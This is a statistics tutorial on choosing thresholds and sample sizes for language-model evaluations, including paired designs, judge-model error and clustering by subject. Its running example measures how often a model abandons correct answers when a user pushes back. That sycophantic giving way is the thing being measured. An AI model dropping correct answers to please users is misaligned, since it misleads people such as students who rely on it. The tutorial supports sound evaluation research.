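A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 41% both add 10,000 abandoned answers per million exchanges. The difference is therefore the right scale for the tutoring service, whose costs depend on the number of abandoned answers. The ratio is better for testing a theory that pressure multiplies the model's existing tendency to abandon answers, because the first rise doubles the rate, while the second increases it by only 2.5%.

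The ratio of two rates depends on which outcome the researchers count. When the rate of abandoned answers doubles from 1% to 2%, the rate of kept answers falls from 99% to 98%, a ratio of 0.99. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it is 2.02 for abandoned answers and 1/2.02 for kept ones, which is a change of the same strength. It also fits mixed models that work on the log-odds scale. But few people can picture what an odds ratio of 1.59 means for users, so a threshold on this scale should come with example rates.

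The choice between a relative and an absolute target matters more when the base rate is unknown. A doubling is a rise of 2 percentage points if the base rate is 2% and 20 points if it is 20%, so researchers who target a doubling must settle on a base rate before they can calculate the number of questions. A target of 5 points is the same size at any base rate, but it could lead researchers to dismiss a rise from 1% to 3% as too small to matter, although the behaviour has become three times as common. If they consider that rise important, they should set a separate, lower threshold for low base rates.

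### Why "small", "medium" and "large" do not help

Many researchers choose a target from Cohen's conventional labels. Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, and the labels are "small" for 0.2, "medium" for 0.5 and "large" for 0.8. In the running example, the standard deviation of the paired difference is √0.1975, or 0.444, so an effect of 5 points has a d of 0.11, which is below "small". If the two conditions disagreed on only 6% of the questions instead of 20%, the standard deviation would be 0.24 and the same 5 points would have a d of 0.21, but the tutoring service would still lose 50,000 correct answers a month.

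The standard deviation can also depend on what researchers treat as one observation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, reports values of d above 30 for one comparison because it calculated the standard deviation from three nearly identical runs. The paper warns against reading these values as conventional effect sizes.

Researchers also treat Cohen's labels as more authoritative than he did. Lakens traces a popular sample-size rule to the claim that the typical social science study has a medium effect. The source of that claim cited Cohen, but he had written that many effects in personality, social and clinical psychology were likely to be small.

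### Testing against the threshold instead of zero

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. With enough data it will flag differences that nobody cares about, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out about its own set of more than 11,000 paired trials. Two other kinds of test use the smallest effect of interest. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes both:

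- A minimum-effect test asks whether the data rule out every effect smaller than the threshold. If they do, the effect is large enough to matter.
- An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect as large as the threshold. If they do, any effect is too small to matter.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the running example, one test checks whether the true difference lies above −5 points and the other whether it lies below +5. Both have to be significant, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. Here are four invented results, all with ψ = 0.20:

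| Questions | Estimate and 90% interval, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 (−4.2 to 6.2) | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 5.0 (1.3 to 8.7) | Pressure raises the rate, but perhaps by less than 5 points |
| 2,000 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.6) | Pressure raises the rate, but by less than 5 points |
| 2,000 | 8.0 (6.4 to 9.6) | Pressure raises the rate by more than 5 points |

In the row with an estimate of 2.0, both the ordinary test and the equivalence test are significant. These results are compatible because an effect can exist and still be too small to matter. With 200 questions, neither test is significant.

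If the researchers want to be able to conclude that there is no effect as large as 5 points, they need a separate calculation. Suppose the true difference is zero, so the variance is simply ψ, or 0.20. Then:

1. Each one-sided test at the 5% level requires the estimate to lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside its limit, so the estimate has to fall between −5 + 1.645 SE and 5 − 1.645 SE.
2. The estimate can miss this range on either side. For 80% power, the chance of a miss is 10% on each side, which puts the ends of the range 1.282 standard errors from zero.
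3. The limit of 5 points therefore equals (1.645 + 1.282) × SE, and n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.20 / 0.05² = 685.4, or 686 questions.

With 621 questions, the equivalence test would have about 75% power. Lakens recommends planning for whichever test needs the larger sample. In his example, which compares two groups at 90% power, the ordinary test needs 133 people per group and the equivalence test needs 136. The running example should have at least 686 independent questions if the researchers want to be able to draw either conclusion.

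The calculation is sensitive to the assumption of no true difference. If pressure raises the rate by 2 points, which is well below the threshold, 686 questions give the equivalence test only about 54% power. Researchers who only need to rule out an increase of 5 points, not a decrease, can use a single one-sided test with 495 questions. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends that a 95% interval, rather than a 90% one, fall within the limits. This stricter criterion would require 841 questions.

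Minimum-effect tests usually need far more data than ordinary tests, because the estimate has to be significantly above the threshold rather than just significantly different from zero. If the true effect is 8 points, an ordinary two-sided test needs 238 questions for 80% power, while a one-sided minimum-effect test against 5 points needs 1,330. If the true effect is exactly 5 points, the minimum-effect test is significant only 5% of the time, however many questions the researchers use.

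*Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* warns that a study designed to detect that effect can still end inconclusively. In the running example, 621 questions give a 90% interval that extends about 2.9 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 5 points, the interval runs from 2.1 to 7.9, which shows that pressure has an effect but not that the effect is at least 5 points.

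### Thresholds chosen after the data

Researchers have to fix the threshold before they see the results, or they can pick one that gives the conclusion they want. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, shows how to report a threshold chosen after the results are known. A reviewer suggested limits of ±7 points after the researchers had looked at their main outcomes. All five comparisons fell within the limits, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory and states that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference is negligible.

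Researchers can instead report the smallest limits that the data could support. For the run of 400 questions, this gives 5.0 + 1.645 × 2.22, or 8.7 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses this approach so that the researchers do not choose the threshold. Readers can then compare 8.7 with their own threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar figures but calls them exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out, not that the remaining effects are negligible. This approach does not help with planning, because researchers need a target before they have data.

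### The objection that any threshold is arbitrary

A sceptic could accept this reasoning and still ask why the threshold is 5 points rather than 4 or 6. The choice matters because detecting a 4-point effect requires 974 questions, compared with only 429 for a 6-point effect.

Lakens argues in *How a power analysis implicitly reveals the smallest effect size you care about* (2017) that anyone who chooses a significance level and a sample size has already accepted a threshold below which an observed effect can't be significant. In his example, researchers expect a d of 0.5 and recruit 86 people per group for 90% power. Their threshold is 0.30, so he infers that they don't care about effects smaller than that unless they say otherwise. By the same reasoning, the team with 621 questions has accepted a threshold of about 3.5 points.

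This reply works against researchers who claim to have no threshold, but it is less convincing as a way to find one. The 3.5 points are the smallest estimate that would be significant, and studies can still reach that when the true effect is smaller. If the true effect is 3 points, 39% of such studies would give a significant result. The design also implies two other possible thresholds. Simonsohn's "small telescopes" rule for replications uses the effect that the original study had 33% power to detect, which would be 2.7 points for a study with 621 questions. The effect detectable with 80% power is 5 points. If researchers chose the sample size for convenience, it gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

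A stated threshold still involves judgement, but readers can examine and challenge the reasons for it, which they can't do when researchers leave the threshold implicit in a sample size. For example, a reader could object that an abandoned answer costs the tutoring service 60 cents rather than 40, which would lower the threshold from 5 points to 3.3.

Psychologists have begun to study whether researchers can set thresholds in practice. In *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) presented a trial with 57 memory researchers at the convention of the Association for Psychological Science. They gave the participants information and a procedure for setting a threshold, and most could name one. Riesthuis and colleagues propose a framework in which researchers reach thresholds by consensus.

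The summary of the trial does not report how closely the participants' thresholds agreed or whether the procedure improved them, and memory research differs from the study of language models. The team in the running example could still adapt the idea. Before the main study, they could show several teachers and developers the figures for abandoned answers per million exchanges and ask each separately which increase would justify a second check. If the answers ranged from 4 to 6 points, the team could plan for 4, which would make the study large enough for every threshold they gave.

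## Calculating the number of questions when the base rate is unknown

The researchers in the running example have a target effect of 5 percentage points, but they don't know how often the model abandons correct answers in the neutral condition. The number of questions they need depends on that base rate. They can still plan the study because, when the effect is a difference in percentage points, they can calculate the largest number of questions that any base rate would require.

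The calculations below assume that questions are independent. Questions from one subject often resemble each other, which usually raises the number needed. Miller and Kotawala both allow for this, and the correction is in the next section. The calculations use a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so the factor in the formulas is 7.85 (7.8489 before rounding). The results are rounded up.

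### Two separate sets of questions

In the simplest design, the researchers run one set of questions in the neutral condition and a different set under pressure. Let p₀ be the rate in the neutral condition and p₁ the rate under pressure. Each question gives a result of 0 or 1, so the variance of a single result is p₀(1 − p₀) in the first set and p₁(1 − p₁) in the second. Because the sets are independent, the two variances add up:

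n per condition = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / δ²

For a rise from 10% to 15%, the variances are 0.09 and 0.1275. Their sum is 0.2175, and 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.05² gives 683 questions per condition, or 1,366 different questions in total. The same 5-point difference needs very different numbers at other base rates:

| Neutral rate | Rate under pressure | Sum of variances | Questions per condition |
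|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.1375 | 432 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.2175 | 683 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.4375 | 1,374 |
| 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.4988 | 1,566 |

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, where a single result is hardest to predict, and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. Detecting a 5-point difference therefore takes at most 1,566 questions per condition, whatever the base rate. If researchers planned for a base rate of 10%, they would use 683 questions per condition, which would give them only 51% power if the base rate turned out to be 30%.

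Planning for a base rate of 50% leads to more questions than necessary if the behaviour is uncommon. If the true base rate is 10%, 1,566 questions per condition are 2.3 times as many as the study needs, although the extra questions would let it detect a difference of 3.2 points. Researchers with good reason to believe that the base rate is at most 20% can plan for a rise from 20% to 25%, which takes 1,091 questions per condition. They should state the reason, because 1,091 questions may be too few if the base rate is above 20%. Some designs also let researchers estimate the base rate during the study and adjust the number of questions.

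### A doubling needs the opposite assumption

Suppose the researchers instead want to detect a doubling of the base rate. The target effect δ is then equal to p₀, and the formula simplifies to

n per condition = 7.85 × (3/p₀ − 5)

| Neutral rate | Rate under pressure | Difference | Questions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2,316 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 432 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 79 |

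The number of questions needed now rises as the behaviour becomes rarer, because the behaviour has to occur often enough to compare the counts. The researchers would expect about 69 abandoned answers across both conditions in the first row, about 65 in the second and about 47 in the third. At a base rate of 1%, it takes thousands of questions to collect that many.

Assuming a base rate of 50% is therefore safe for detecting an absolute difference but wrong for detecting a ratio. A doubling from 50% would bring the rate to 100%, and the formula gives only 8 questions per condition. Less extreme errors can also leave the study too small. If the researchers assume 20% and run 79 questions per condition, but the base rate is 5%, they have about a 22% chance of detecting the doubling.

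The number of questions needed to detect a given ratio grows without limit as the base rate p₀ approaches zero, so no sample size is large enough for every base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, detecting a doubling takes 23,508 questions per condition. The researchers have to choose the lowest base rate at which a doubling would still matter to them and calculate the number of questions from that. They may find that the ratio matters less than they thought, because a doubling from 0.1% adds only one abandoned answer per thousand exchanges.

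A study sized to detect a difference of 5 percentage points at the worst-case base rate can also detect some smaller differences when the behaviour is rare. With 1,566 questions per condition, the power is 98% for a rise from 1% to 3% and 63% for a rise from 1% to 2%.

### The same questions in both conditions

The running example uses each question in both conditions. The variance of the paired difference is then ψ − δ², where ψ is the discordant share, so

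n = 7.85 × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

where n is the total number of questions, each asked in both conditions. For a target effect of 5 points:

| Discordant share ψ | Variance | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0975 | 307 |
| 0.20 | 0.1975 | 621 |
| 0.30 | 0.2975 | 935 |

Kotawala writes the same formula in terms of the two rates and the correlation between the results. He tested it on three real pairs of models by repeatedly drawing samples of the recommended size from their results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 77% to 83% of the draws, close to the intended 80%. McNemar's test calculates its standard error as if there were no true difference, so a sample-size calculation for that test replaces ψ − δ² with ψ in the term for the significance threshold. This raises the required number of questions from 621 to 626.

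The base rate still matters because it limits ψ, the discordant share, which equals p₀ + p₁ minus twice the share of questions on which the model gives way in both conditions. With rates of 10% and 15%, ψ can be as low as 0.05, if the model gives way under pressure on every question where it gives way in the neutral condition, and the study then needs 150 questions. ψ can be as high as 0.25, if the model never gives way in both conditions on the same question, and the study then needs 778. A ψ of 0.30 would require a higher base rate.

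Now suppose that the results in the two conditions are independent. The model gives way only in the neutral condition on p₀(1 − p₁) of the questions, and only under pressure on p₁(1 − p₀). With rates of 10% and 15%:

1. ψ = 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.22
2. ψ − δ² = 0.22 − 0.0025 = 0.2175
3. n = 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 683 questions

For any pair of rates, the variance is the same as for two separate sets, because p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) − (p₁ − p₀)² simplifies to p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁). Pairing still halves the number of different questions, from 1,366 to 683, but the model gives the same number of answers.

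If the model tends to give way on the same questions in both conditions, the correlation is positive and the study needs fewer questions. In the invented run of 400, the model gave way in both conditions on 2.5% of the questions, compared with the 1.5% expected under independence. This correlation of only 0.09 reduces the required number of questions from 683 to 621.

The unpaired number per condition is therefore a cautious bound for a paired study, provided the correlation is not negative. With an unknown base rate and a 5-point target, 1,566 questions, each asked in both conditions, are enough. Chandrahas (2026) relied on the same reasoning in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results. He had only the overall accuracy of nine models on MMLU, not their results on each question, so he had to use an unpaired test. It found no significant difference for three of the eight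 gaps between neighbouring models. He treats three as an upper limit because some questions are hard for every model, which would make a paired test more sensitive.

A negative correlation is possible but less likely. The model might change doubtful answers when the user politely asks it to repeat them, but keep those same answers when the user contradicts it. In the most extreme case, the model would change its answer in exactly one condition on every question. Then ψ would be 1, and the study would need 3,132 questions.

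### Guessing the discordant share from other evaluations

Researchers who find 1,566 questions too many may look for evidence that the correlation is well above zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on various benchmarks. On many of the benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference in correctness was about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. Two independent results with similar rates would have twice that variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Kotawala found a similar result for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where an unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. For half of the pairs, the factor was between 1.60 and 2.75.

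With a base rate of 10%, Wang's rule gives a variance of 0.09, which requires 283 questions. The variance in the running example is 0.1975, so a study with 283 questions would have only 47% power. The rule comes from tests in which two models answer the same questions and both tend to get the difficult ones wrong. The questions on which a model gives way to a user may not be the ones on which it changes its answer unprompted. Wang also notes that all his data measure correctness and that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation. His rule is reasonable to report as a lower scenario alongside the cautious number, but relying on it alone requires evidence from the behaviour under study.

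### A factor of two lost in the calculator

Many power calculators only handle separate question sets, so researchers may try to adapt their output to a paired study, commonly by multiplying the number of questions by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows how this can give half the correct number.

Kotawala's example compares two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their results. The variance of the paired difference is 0.2275 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24), or 0.327, and the correct number is 1,028 questions. The shortcut multiplies 736 by 0.70 to get 515. This is too low because the 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's results, while the difference includes the variance of both. Kotawala proves that the ratio of the shortcut's answer to the correct one approaches one half as the difference between the models shrinks. He considers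 the error most serious for close comparisons, where it can make a benchmark that is too small appear large enough.

He says that three of the five formulas and tools he examined give 736. He considers the mistake a user error that these tools make easy, and does not claim that it occurs in published studies. For separate sets of questions, the formula above gives 1,468 per condition at these accuracies, so 736 is not a complete answer for either design.

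Functions and software versions may define their output differently, so researchers should first test a calculator on a case they can work out by hand. For a rise from 5% to 10% with separate sets, it should return about 430 questions per condition, or 424 if it uses Cohen's arcsine formula. A result near 212 means that the output covers only one condition's variance and researchers have to double it. If the team in the running example failed to do so and ran half of its 621 questions, its power would fall from 80% to 51%.

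### Why repeated answers help only up to a limit

If questions are scarce, researchers can sample several answers to each one. Miller separates the variance from chance in the answers from the variance between questions, and sampling more answers reduces only the first.

Suppose that on one question the model abandons its answer with a probability of 20% in the neutral condition and 60% under pressure. The true difference for this question is 40 points. On another question it might be zero. The variance of these true differences across questions is ω², and repeated answers do not change it. The chance variation in the answers to a single question has an average variance of σ₀² in the neutral condition and σ₁² under pressure. With K answers per question in each condition, Miller's paired formula becomes

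n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / δ²

With one answer per condition, the expression in brackets equals ψ − δ², so this is the earlier formula with the variance split into its sources.

Miller's example of 969 questions uses ω² = 1/9 and a target effect of 3 points. It sets σ₀² and σ₁² to zero, as if the researchers knew each model's exact probability of a correct answer. He derives the 1/9 from two models whose probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. But each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the example would need 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. His advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions therefore depends on a lower correlation than the one he states.

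In a second example, Miller assumes 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and a variance of 1/6 for each model's answers. He gives the smallest detectable effect as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. (The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 with ordinary rounding.) Repetition does not reduce ω², so even an unlimited number of answers would only lower the smallest detectable effect to 6.6 points, and ten answers per question achieve most of that reduction.

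The same limit applies to the running example. Suppose that 0.08 of its variance of 0.1975 comes from true differences between questions and 0.1175 from chance in the answers:

| Answers per question in each condition | Variance | Questions | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1975 | 621 | 1,242 |
| 2 | 0.1388 | 436 | 1,744 |
| 5 | 0.1035 | 325 | 3,250 |
| 10 | 0.0918 | 289 | 5,780 |
| Unlimited | 0.0800 | 252 | Unlimited |

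Asking each question more than once reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers. If new questions cost nothing, the researchers should ask each question once per condition and spend the rest of the budget on more questions. If an expert has to write every question, asking each one two to five times per condition may be cheaper. The researchers then have to average the answers to each question in each condition and use a paired t-test on the averages, because McNemar's test requires a single yes or no per question in each condition.

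How much it helps to sample several answers per question depends on how much of the variance comes from chance in the answers. Wang found that this chance usually contributed more than differences between questions. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, two typical models with accuracies near 50% had to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result in an unpaired analysis and by 8 points in a paired one. When the analysis was paired and also averaged over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points were enough. The gain was largest for closely related models. For two training runs from the same starting point, the standard error due to the questions was about one sixth of that due to the sampled answers.

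Pressure may work strongly on some questions and not at all on others, so ω² may be large even when both conditions use the same model. The researchers cannot know this in advance, but they can estimate ω²'s share of the variance from earlier data with several answers per question. Without such data, they should plan for one answer per question and not count on any gain from repetition.

When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, without written reasoning, researchers can remove the chance in its answers by using the probability it assigns to each option instead of a sampled answer. Miller recommends this where possible, but warns against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. In his example, a model's probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model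 always gives its more probable answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average rate. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, are consistent with the increase in variance between questions. Most of the noise came from the questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, but the total was similar.

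### Repeated ratings by a judge

A program can read the chosen letter in a multiple-choice answer. If the model replies in free text, someone has to decide whether a reply such as "You raise a good point, though I would still lean towards B" counts as abandoning the answer. Researchers often leave this decision to a second language model, called a judge, and some ask it for several ratings of each reply and combine them.

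These extra ratings add much less information than the same number of independent ratings would. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether 250 responses agreed with a reference answer, rating each response ten times under each of three prompts. For the 150 responses that were about evenly divided between right and wrong, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

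The reason is that a judge who misreads a reply tends to misread it every time. If r is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, N ratings are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

independent ones. (This r concerns ratings of one item and is separate from the intraclass correlation ρ between questions of one subject.) In one of the settings, r was 0.885, so ten ratings were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.885), or 1.12. As N grows, the value approaches 1/r, which here is 1.13. Even the least correlated judge under that prompt, with r = 0.503, could never reach the value of two independent ratings. Zhang and Martinez extrapolated these limits from ten ratings, so they did not observe what happens with a hundred. They calculate that treating the ten ratings as independent typically makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small.

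Another answer from the model under study gives new information about how it behaves on the question, whereas another rating only reassesses an existing answer. One rating per answer is usually enough, and the money is better spent on more questions or on people who check the judge.

### How judge errors shrink the effect

A judge's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of abandoned answers that the judge recognises as abandoned. Specificity is the share of kept answers that it recognises as kept, so one minus the specificity is the false-positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, express the rate that a judge reports as

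judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + false-positive rate

When the researchers subtract the judged rate in one condition from that in the other, the false-positive rate cancels out:

judged difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.85. The true rates of 10% and 15% appear as 13.5% and 17.75%, so the 5-point effect shrinks to 4.25 points. If the judge errs independently in the two conditions, its errors also raise the variance of the paired difference from 0.1975 to 0.2483. The study then needs 7.85 × 0.2483 / 0.0425², or 1,080 questions. With the original 621, it would have 57% power, even though most people would consider this a good judge.

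When a behaviour is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper about harmful posts on online platforms, gives the relative error in the judged rate as approximately f/θ − (1 − s + f), where f is the false-positive rate, s the sensitivity and θ the true rate. With f = 5%, s = 90% and θ = 1%, the error is 5 − 0.15 = 4.85, or 485%, so the judged rate is 5.85% instead of 1%. Among 10,000 answers, the judge would correctly flag 90 of the 100 abandoned ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 others.

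Here is what this does to a doubling from 1% to 2%, with separate question sets:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Judged rates | Questions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00% and 2.00% | 2,316 |
| 90% | 5% | 5.85% and 6.70% | 12,775 |
| 100% | 5% | 5.95% and 6.90% | 10,454 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.40% and 2.29% | 3,541 |

Raising the sensitivity to 100% saves relatively little, while reducing the false-positive rate to 0.5% removes most of the problem. Researchers should therefore test a judge of rare behaviour on many answers that do not show the behaviour. With only 50 such answers, judges with false-positive rates of 0.5% and 2% could easily both make no mistakes.

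### When the judge errs differently in each condition

The shrinkage rule assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions. Under pressure, a model may apologise or praise the user's suggestion before repeating its original answer, and a judge could mistake this politeness for agreement. Suppose the model abandons 10% of its answers in both conditions. The judge's sensitivity is 90% throughout, but its specificity is 95% for neutral replies and 90% for replies under pressure. The judged rates would then be 13.5% and 18%, a difference of 4.5 percentage points when the true difference is zero. Adding questions would not correct this error and would make the false result more statistically significant.

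*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a real case using the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Their sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

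Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the judged rate by solving their equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this correction turns 13.5% back into 10%. It does not restore the lost power, because dividing by 0.85 enlarges the difference and its standard error by the same factor. The researchers also have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a judged rate of 30%, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled answers, even if the judge rates an unlimited number of others. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to test a model against a maximum failure rate, by converting that maximum into the rate an imperfect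 judge would report.

The correction can also make a comparison less accurate if researchers estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to both conditions. In Fiedler's biology case, this changed the estimates from −12.7 and −11.5 points to −33.0 and −21.8. A different method, which used separate labels for each model, got the direction right but overestimated the gap at about 14 points. The team in the running example should therefore have people label answers from both conditions and compare the judge's error rates before relying on any correction.

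This is still necessary when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies with no true difference and ran ordinary tests on the judges' ratings. In one setting with yes-or-no ratings, about 37% of the tests were significant instead of the expected 5%, even though Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.80 "almost perfect". The simulations included strongly biased judges, so the 37% is not an estimate for a typical study, but it shows that a high kappa does not rule out many false positives.

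Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from a random subset of answers labelled by people and subtracts it from the result. For a paired study, people have to label both answers to each question in the subset. He also gives a formula for the number of human-labelled questions that would provide the same precision:

effective number = L / [1 − R² × (1 − L/N)]

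L is the number of questions labelled by people, N the number rated by the judge, and R² the squared correlation between the two sets of results. For the paired differences in the running example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an R² of about 0.57. If people label 30 of the 621 questions, the minimum Arawjo advises, the study gives about as much precision as 66 human-labelled questions and can detect an effect of roughly 15 points. To match the precision of 621 perfectly labelled questions, the team could have the judge rate 2,000 questions and people label about 320 of them. The sample-size calculation therefore has to include the number of human labels as well as the number of questions.

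## Correcting for questions grouped by subject

The 621 questions in the running example are enough only if each one adds independent information, and fifty law questions may not. If the model is unusually likely to give way to pressure on law, it will do so on many of the fifty, and the last question will add less information than the first. Survey statisticians had the same problem when they interviewed several people in each neighbourhood, and their correction also works for questions grouped by subject.

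### The design effect

Suppose a study has J subjects with m questions each, so n = J × m questions in total. Every result has variance σ². Two results from the same subject have correlation ρ, and results from different subjects are uncorrelated. This ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between subjects. The variance of the overall average follows in three steps:

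1. The sum of the m results in one subject contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Its variance is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
2. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the subject's average, (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. Averaging over J independent subjects divides this by J, which gives (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Researchers can multiply the number of independent questions they would need by it to get the number of grouped questions required, or divide the number of grouped questions they have by it to get the equivalent number of independent questions.

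With 700 questions in 14 subjects, m is 50. If ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 700 questions give the same precision as 700/3.45, or about 203, independent ones. Adding questions in the same subjects helps less and less, and however large m becomes, the 14 subjects never give more precision than 14/0.05 = 280 independent questions.

Even a small ρ can greatly widen the margin of error when groups are large, but ρ has no effect when every group contains a single question. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, uses the formula in step 2 to allow for votes on the same prompt. The correction made almost no difference in the real data because voters rarely shared a prompt. The correction mattered much more in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), whose questions about industrial maintenance are variants built from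 a limited set of rules. Across 30 models, ρ within a rule ranged from 0.872 to 0.914. The design effect was about 40, which left the equivalent of roughly 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Shared difficulty cancels, but varying effects remain

Both of these values of ρ could mislead the team in the running example, because each describes a rate in one condition. The team wants to estimate the difference between two conditions on the same questions, so it needs the ρ of the paired difference.

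Suppose the neutral rate averages 10% and varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The between-subject variance is 0.067², or 0.0045, and the total variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so ρ for the neutral rate is 0.05. Suppose also that pressure adds exactly 5 points in every subject. The ρ of the paired difference is then zero, and the effective sample size is the full 700 questions. If the researchers used the neutral rate's ρ of 0.05 by mistake, they would calculate a detectable effect of 8.7 points instead of 4.7.

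Relying on the neutral rate's ρ can also lead researchers to correct too little. If the neutral rate is 10% in every subject, its ρ is zero, but pressure could still add 15 points in some subjects and nothing in others. The researchers would then need a correction that they could not have predicted from the neutral rate.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) is a study of when language models name individuals in their answers. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each. For the rate of naming, the correlation within a prompt (ρ) was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The researchers applied a design effect when they compared different sets of prompts, but not when they compared models. Every model had answered every prompt, which made the comparison between models more precise, and the usual design effect would have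 wrongly widened its intervals.

What remains in a paired design is τ, the variation of the true effect between subjects. Dividing its square by the variance of the paired difference gives

ρ of the paired difference = τ² / (ψ − δ²)

With ψ = 0.20, a target effect of 5 points and τ = 6 points, ρ = 0.0036/0.1975 = 0.018. If the subject effects are normally distributed around 5 points, this τ means that pressure lowers the rate in about one subject in five. Although ρ is small, 50 questions per subject give a design effect of 1.89, so the 700 questions provide only as much precision as about 370 independent ones.

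### What 14 subjects can detect

If the team's claim covers only these 14 subjects, error comes only from the choice of questions within each subject. The within-subject variance w is ψ − δ² − τ² = 0.1939, and the detectable effect is 2.80 × √(0.1939/700), or 4.7 points.

If the claim covers subjects like these, the choice of subjects adds error:

detectable effect = (t for α + t for power) × √(τ²/J + w/n)

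The t values replace the earlier z values because the researchers have to estimate the spread between subjects from only 14 averages. For J subjects, the t distribution has J − 1 degrees of freedom, and its tails are wider than the normal distribution's when J is small. With 14 subjects, the t values are 2.16 and 0.87, which sum to 3.03, compared with 2.80 for the z values. Jakiela's *Lecture 11*, a university lecture on grouped experiments, also combines t values with the design effect. The two terms under the square root are 0.0036/14 = 0.000257 and 0.1939/700 = 0.000277, so the detectable effect is 3.03 × 0.0231, or 7.0 points.

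The obvious remedy is to run more questions, but it works badly here. With 500 questions per subject instead of 50, the second term falls to a tenth and the first stays where it was. The detectable effect drops from 7.0 to only 5.1 points, for ten times the cost. With unlimited questions the second term disappears, which leaves a floor:

smallest detectable effect = (t for α + t for power) × τ/√J

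For 14 subjects and τ = 6 points, this floor is 3.03 × 6/√14, or 4.9 points. A target of 5 points is just above the floor, so reaching it would take about 920 questions per subject. The total would be nearly 12,900 questions, more than the 12,032 in all of MMLU-Pro. A target of 4 points is below the floor, so the team could not reach it by adding more questions per subject.

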